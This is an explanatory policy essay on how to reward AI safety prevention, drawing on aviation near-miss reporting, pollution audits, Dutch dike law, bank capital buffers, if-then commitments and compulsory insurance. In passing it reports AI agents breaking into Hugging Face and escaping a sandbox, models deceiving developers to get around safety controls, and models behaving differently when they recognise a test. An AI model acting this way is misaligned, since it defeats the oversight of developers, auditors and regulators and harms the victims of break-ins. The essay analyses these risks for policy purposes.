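One morning's trading is also weak evidence that investors reward safety. The company's value had already fallen by about a third from the $2 trillion it reached on its first day, so large movements weren't unusual. Investors may have taken the encryption rumours as a sign that Anthropic was ahead. To estimate the effect of the delay itself, a researcher would need to compare the company's share price movement with those of similar companies that day, and ideally do the same for several other announcements.

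Critics were harder to satisfy. Shortly before the delay, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic wasn't a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Amodei now proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more powerful model for this purpose. Anthropic itself would try a 14-day wait. This difference is roughly what we would expect from the two-company example, because a company can accept a much longer wait if its rivals must wait too.

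### Penalty or reward

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that good behaviour spreads through a "Race to the Top". He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

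Some outside evidence supports the claim that rivals copy Anthropic. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one. In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI soon promised the same. But companies give up much less by copying a published framework than by withholding a model, and the promise about evaluators has proved difficult to keep. thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are letting evaluators in but not giving them full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

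thezvi also doubts the evidence from recruits. People who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its values, so rivals may get an exaggerated idea of how much those values matter to candidates. And by staying at the front to set an example, Anthropic encourages others to build more powerful AI as well as safer AI. Amodei accepts that there is a tension here. He agrees that his strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

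Employees seem to want restraint from other developers as well as their own employers. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. thezvi explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked for a way to coordinate later, not for a slowdown now. Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, so it doesn't show how many would leave a company that refused to slow down. A few people have left over safety, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic and spoke at the November protest.

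A company that waits for long probably still loses ground to competitors. The training pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, while companies are often months apart, so no company clearly gave up its lead. The costs of these pauses were closer to the example's $0.5 billion in delayed sales than to its $3 billion loss when customers leave for a rival. For pauses this short, praise from policymakers, easier recruitment or less blame after an incident could make waiting worthwhile. No comparable evidence shows that these rewards would cover the cost of falling behind.

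Anthropic says it may extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If a rival releases a stronger model in the meantime, Anthropic would lose customers as well as time by extending the delay.

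## What makes prevention easier to reward, or able to last without reward?

When a developer delays a model, its customers can see the delay but not the disaster it may have prevented. Airlines, dike builders and bank supervisors have faced the same problem for decades, and some have found ways around it. A few of their methods give people a reason to reward prevention before anyone knows the outcome. Others keep prevention going even if nobody is grateful for it.

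| Obstacle | Remedy | Working example | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees the disaster that didn't happen | Collect near misses | US aviation | Incident reports |
| People judge a precaution by its outcome | Have outsiders check it beforehand | Pollution audits | Audits and safety cases |
| Attention fades | Legal standards, reserved money, regular decisions | Dutch dikes, bank capital | Little so far |
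| Whoever acts early gets blamed | Agree in advance what will trigger action | Flood aid in Bangladesh | If-then commitments |
| Those who pay are organised | Give another organised group a stake in safety | Nuclear insurance | Proposals for compulsory insurance |

### Near misses in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

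The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by paying NASA to collect reports of near misses. NASA couldn't punish anyone, so pilots had less reason to hide things from it. The reporting system opened in April 1976, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains how the Aviation Safety Reporting System works. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule can report it within ten days. If the FAA later finds out, it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence, provided there was no crime or accident and the pilot has a clean record for the previous five years. Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the pilot for details. NASA then removes everything that could identify the pilot and destroys the original. If the report reveals a hazard, the analysts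 alert whoever can fix it, since NASA has no power to do so itself.

This arrangement rewards the pilot for reporting, whether or not the report prevents an accident. The number of reports has grown from about 400 a month at first to 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Many of the resulting fixes are small. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X so that crews wouldn't mistake a stretch of pavement for a taxiway. But NASA also says the reports contributed to a 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight.

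Nobody knows how many accidents the system has prevented, and NASA calls the number "unknowable". The volume of reports mainly shows that pilots trust the system. It can't show whether flying is getting safer, because reporting is voluntary and the volume also depends on the number of flights. In 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, reports fell by almost 40%.

Airlines seem to learn from some near misses but not others. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used American data from 1990 to 2007 and found that airlines improved after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They didn't improve after near misses without a clear warning of danger, which is consistent with the near-miss experiments. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents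 Are Lacking*, a study of 2,208 voluntary reports by European pilots, found that confidential reporting helps people learn from incidents, but that the reports offered too few lessons, especially about incidents caused by pilots' poor decisions.

Collecting near misses also achieves little if nobody acts on them. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Between October 2021 and December 2024, the airport had more than 15,000 near misses between helicopters and airliners, according to Flying's *NTSB Urges ‘Immediate Action’ at D.C. Airport Following Fatal Midair*. That is about thirteen a day. Investigators counted only 85 in which the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

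The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates such accidents, found that the FAA had data on these encounters but neither analysed it properly nor acted in time. The FAA also didn't act when local controllers raised concerns, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). Past luck may have made the danger harder to notice. Homendy's *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026) explains that controllers often relied on pilots to see and avoid each other, and were less likely to notice when this was failing because it had repeatedly worked.

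Failing to act on reports can also eventually stop people from making them. Pierobon (2026), in *Trusting the Process*, argues that voluntary reporting works only if people believe that a report will bring a meaningful response.

### Incident reports from AI developers

AI laws now require some reporting, but mostly of harm that has already happened. Under California's SB 53, theft of a model or loss of control over it counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The definition also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, which are closer to near misses.

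This definition didn't cover the most important AI near miss of 2026. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 didn't apply to the break-in by OpenAI's agents, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls this a mistake. In August OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law, partly by requiring developers to monitor for serious incidents during training and testing (Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Under a law modelled on aviation rules, a developer would also have to report an agent that escaped its sandbox and did no damage.

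Aviation's incentives would be harder to copy. A pilot who reports a mistake escapes a penalty, whereas a large AI developer can face a penalty for failing to report an incident. That penalty is at most $1 million, which is small for a company with billions in revenue. Reports would also be harder to keep confidential. A report about an airliner could come from any of thousands of crews, but only a few companies train frontier models, so readers could often guess which one had the incident. Rivals might also learn trade secrets from the details.

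The lessons may not last as long, either. A warning about the mountain near Dulles would have been useful for years, but AI developers replace their models every few months, and a weakness in one may not exist in the next. Reports about testing environments or monitoring failures would probably stay useful longer than reports about a particular model.

### Who chooses the auditor

People can also judge prevention by asking an outsider to inspect it before the outcome is known. A good inspection gives a careful manager something to show investors or voters after a year without a disaster. But in many industries, the company being inspected chooses and pays the inspector.

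Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. The factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements. They later added bonuses for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid.

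The White House accord leaves AI companies to hire their own auditors. A government could instead collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors itself. This would remove one reason for auditors to please the company, but their work would still be hard to check. In Gujarat, a second team could check a reading by putting a probe into the same chimney. AI auditors have no agreed measure of catastrophic risk that a second team could repeat, and a model may behave better when it detects a test. Because there are so few developers, an auditor might also go easy on one in the hope of working there later.

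In several dangerous industries, auditors check a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha explosion, which killed 167 people. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed that the developer of a frontier AI model could make a safety case by arguing that the model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, that controls would prevent it from causing one, or that it can be trusted even though it could do harm. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it stops working as models become more capable.

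A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board, although contractors had recently completed its safety case. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the contractors had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and that an independent adviser had approved the work anyway. The people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years. A safety case should prevent people from treating the absence of a disaster as proof of safety.

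### Dutch dikes and bank buffers

Audits help only while somebody keeps paying for them. In the Netherlands, the law sets how strong the main dikes must be, so strengthening them doesn't depend on whether it wins a minister votes. After a storm in 1953 killed 1,836 people there, government advisers compared the cost of higher dikes with the damage from floods. They recommended that the coastal defences of the most populous region withstand a water level expected once in 10,000 years. Parliament wrote such standards into law in 1996 and required regular inspections. Under the current rules, by 2050 anyone living behind a main dike should have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a flood each year.

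The money is also hard to divert. Regional water boards, some of them centuries older than the Dutch state, levy their own taxes and pay about half the cost of strengthening the main dikes. Most of the rest comes from the national Delta Fund, which receives more than €1 billion a year and whose spending is planned more than a decade ahead. A commissioner proposes the work each year, but ministers and parliament decide.

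A committee led by the former minister Cees Veerman recommended the fund in 2008, more than fifty years after the great flood, and described the danger as urgent but not acute. Parliament created the fund without waiting for another disaster. An inspection reported in 2011 found that about a third of the main dikes fell short of the standard. The law had exposed this problem before a flood did, but hadn't prevented it. The Dutch may need less persuading than most people, because much of their country lies below sea level and high rivers forced about 250,000 people to evacuate in 1995.

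Bank regulators have tried a different way to make prevention routine. Under international rules agreed after the 2008 financial crisis, they can require banks to build up extra capital when lending is booming and let them use it in a downturn. The requirement is unpopular in good times, when banks complain about the cost and borrowers want cheap loans. Many countries have therefore given the job of watching for dangers to the banking system to a financial-stability committee. Britain's committee, part of the central bank, must review the requirement every quarter. By the end of 2019 it had raised the requirement to 1% of banks' risk-weighted assets and announced a further rise to 2%. When the pandemic struck in March 2020, it cut the requirement to zero and estimated that this would give banks the capacity to lend up to £190 billion.

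International evidence gives more support to clear authority as the explanation than to the committee's independence from politicians. Rochelle Edge and Nellie Liang reported in 2020 that countries were more likely to use this capital requirement if their committees had stronger powers and fewer member agencies, and more likely still if the committee or the finance ministry could set the requirement directly. If independence mattered most, finance ministries should have been the most reluctant to use it. The US Federal Reserve is highly independent and can impose the requirement, yet it had never done so before the pandemic. Countries that create strong committees may also be more cautious in other ways, so the committees may not explain all of the difference.

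A legal safety standard would be harder to write for AI than for dikes. Dutch engineers have long records of water levels, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, so a limit on their yearly probability would be difficult to enforce. Dedicated funding and regular decisions would be easier to copy. Congress could charge developers a fee to fund the federal centre that tests AI models, instead of giving it a small yearly grant. Congress could also require a committee to decide every few months whether to tighten safeguards, and to publish its reasons, so that it would have to justify doing nothing as well as acting.

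### Deciding before the warning comes

Officials can reduce the blame for acting early by agreeing in advance what evidence will require action. Before the 2020 monsoon, the United Nations and its partners arranged to release money to people along the Jamuna river in Bangladesh if forecasts predicted a severe flood. In July the forecasts reached the agreed level, and the World Food Programme sent about $53 each to more than 20,000 households, mostly before the flood peaked. Ashley Pople and colleagues compared these households with similar ones that the programme hadn't managed to pay. Those who were paid were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood. If no flood had come, officials could have said they had followed the agreed plan. Sencer had no such protection in 1976, because nobody had settled what evidence would justify vaccinating the country.

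If-then commitments apply this idea to AI by specifying which safeguard a developer must have once a model reaches a certain capability. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer might have to keep it from the public until reliable protections against misuse were in place. Holden Karnofsky described the approach in a 2024 paper, before he led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy.

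AI companies have a mixed record of keeping their safety commitments. Anthropic kept one in May 2025, when it released a model with extra safeguards, but in 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause training. The safeguards required money and engineering work, whereas a pause could have made the company lose its place among the leaders. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities by February 2025, and several missed the deadline. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on how well they had kept a different set of promises, made to the White House. The average score was 52%, although the researchers could count only what the companies had disclosed.

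Even a binding commitment can fail if it relies on the wrong measure. Since 1991, American law has required bank supervisors to take increasingly severe action as a bank's capital falls below set levels. Silicon Valley Bank still met its capital requirements shortly before the run, so this rule didn't require supervisors to step in. A capability test could fail in the same way if a model performs worse when it recognises the test, a problem the Bangladeshi forecasters didn't have with the river.

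Commitments also need a penalty for breaking them. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, suggests that developers could put up bonds and lose the money if they failed to act once a declared threshold was met. In the earlier example of two companies, each gained $2 billion by releasing a faulty model, so a bond of more than $2 billion would make both wait. Someone independent would still have to decide whether the threshold had been met, since admitting it would cost the developer $2 billion.

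### Whether insurers could push for safety

Liability law gives companies a reason to prevent harm, but a company can't pay out more than it owns. If a developer worth $10 billion could cause $500 billion of damage, it can lose only 2% of that amount in lawsuits. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". Compulsory insurance could help by giving insurers a reason to worry about the risk too. They can charge dangerous customers more, inspect them or refuse to cover them. They are also organised enough to lobby, which the public usually isn't. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites the car airbag as a safety technology that insurers pressed the government to require.

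Insurance can also make companies more careless, because somebody else pays for their accidents. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this moral hazard, and that this can happen for catastrophic AI risks if the law is well designed. A law that required about $100 million of general cover would do little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes where the law allowed it, and the largest AI companies would buy cover from their own subsidiaries. Trout would require a few frontier developers to carry $2 billion or more of cover for named catastrophes and forbid them to buy it from their own subsidiaries. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which has an interest in such a law, although it didn't fund the research.

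The market may not offer that much cover. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few would insure a developer for several hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. For $300 million of cover, that is $18 million to $30 million a year. Insurers would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million. Trout therefore suggests that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, or that the government threaten to make insurers share the risk. Members of a mutual would have reason to watch one another, since they would all pay for any member's accident. They would also all want to keep the price low, so the law would need to require the mutual to have strong finances.

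Nuclear insurance is a somewhat encouraging example. American insurers, which have covered reactors jointly since 1957, inspect each site and charge more for those they consider riskier. Trout reports a 1981 study that inferred from insurers' prices that they expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 years of operating one reactor. A government-commissioned report put the rate at once in 20,000 years. Later accident data supported the insurers' estimate. However, the study came two years after the Three Mile Island accident, so the prices may partly have reflected it. The cover is also limited, so insurers have never had to price the full cost of a catastrophe.

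Insurers did much worse with dangers they hadn't thought about. Before September 2001, they typically included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. After the attacks, Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Life insurers coped fairly well with COVID-19 because they had long planned for pandemics, but business interruption insurers lost heavily because they hadn't foreseen long lockdowns.

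Insurers could at least think about AI-assisted biological weapons and escaped models in advance, but they have almost no data on how likely either is. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity policy professor Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could compare the risks of different AI companies, because insurers have struggled to do this for cyberattacks. Trout replies that insurers could still require certain safeguards before offering cover, and that even crude premiums based on a company's size would discourage it from deploying models too widely.

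A limit on cover also weakens an insurer's incentive to help prevent the very worst disasters. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster. Halving that risk would save the public $250 million a year on average, but it would save an insurer with a $2 billion limit only $1 million, so the insurer would have little reason to pay for expensive safety research. Trout thinks the limit matters less than this suggests, because safety efforts probably don't increase much once the potential damage passes a certain level. That could be true if the same precautions prevent both a $2 billion accident and a $500 billion one.

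### Preparing for prevention to fail

A disaster could still happen even if all of these remedies worked. If a safeguard has a 99% chance of stopping each independent attempt to misuse a model, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the first hundred will succeed. Mengesha argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on stopping disasters and neglect what companies, governments and operators of critical systems would do together if that failed. This work, called preparedness, is also a kind of prevention.

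The Hugging Face break-in supports the complaint, because OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible only after the victim had announced the attack. Other fields have procedures for emergencies. International health rules set deadlines for countries to report dangerous outbreaks, and nuclear regulators use a common scale to describe accidents. Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would each file their plan for a given emergency. A public authority would then check the plans for gaps and conflicts.

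Part of the case for the registry comes from experiments in which people had to contribute money to avoid a shared catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much was needed to prevent it. Mengesha sees the same problem in AI safety, where companies disagree about which risks are unacceptable and can't see how others would respond. Companies could use a registry to see one another's plans, but not to find out where the danger begins.

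Prevention's failures don't by themselves show that preparing to respond deserves more money. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a $100 billion disaster. Halving the chance saves $5 billion on average, and so does halving the damage. Once a government has done one, adding the other saves only another $2.5 billion, because the better prevention works, the less expected damage is left for a response to reduce. Mengesha's stronger point is that so few people have worked on coordinated response that the next dollar might achieve more there.

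That reasoning doesn't hold for a disaster that nobody survives, because no response can help afterwards. Mengesha accepts that prevention still matters most for existential risk. A response plan also needs time to work, and a cyberattack by AI agents could be over before officials had worked out whom to contact.

Preparing to respond to a disaster may be easier to reward than preventing one. Drills and minor incidents show fairly soon whether an emergency plan works, so the people who wrote it can get credit within a few years. That credit could help sustain the work Mengesha wants. It could also lead governments to favour emergency plans over less visible safeguards, so they would need to protect funding for those safeguards separately.
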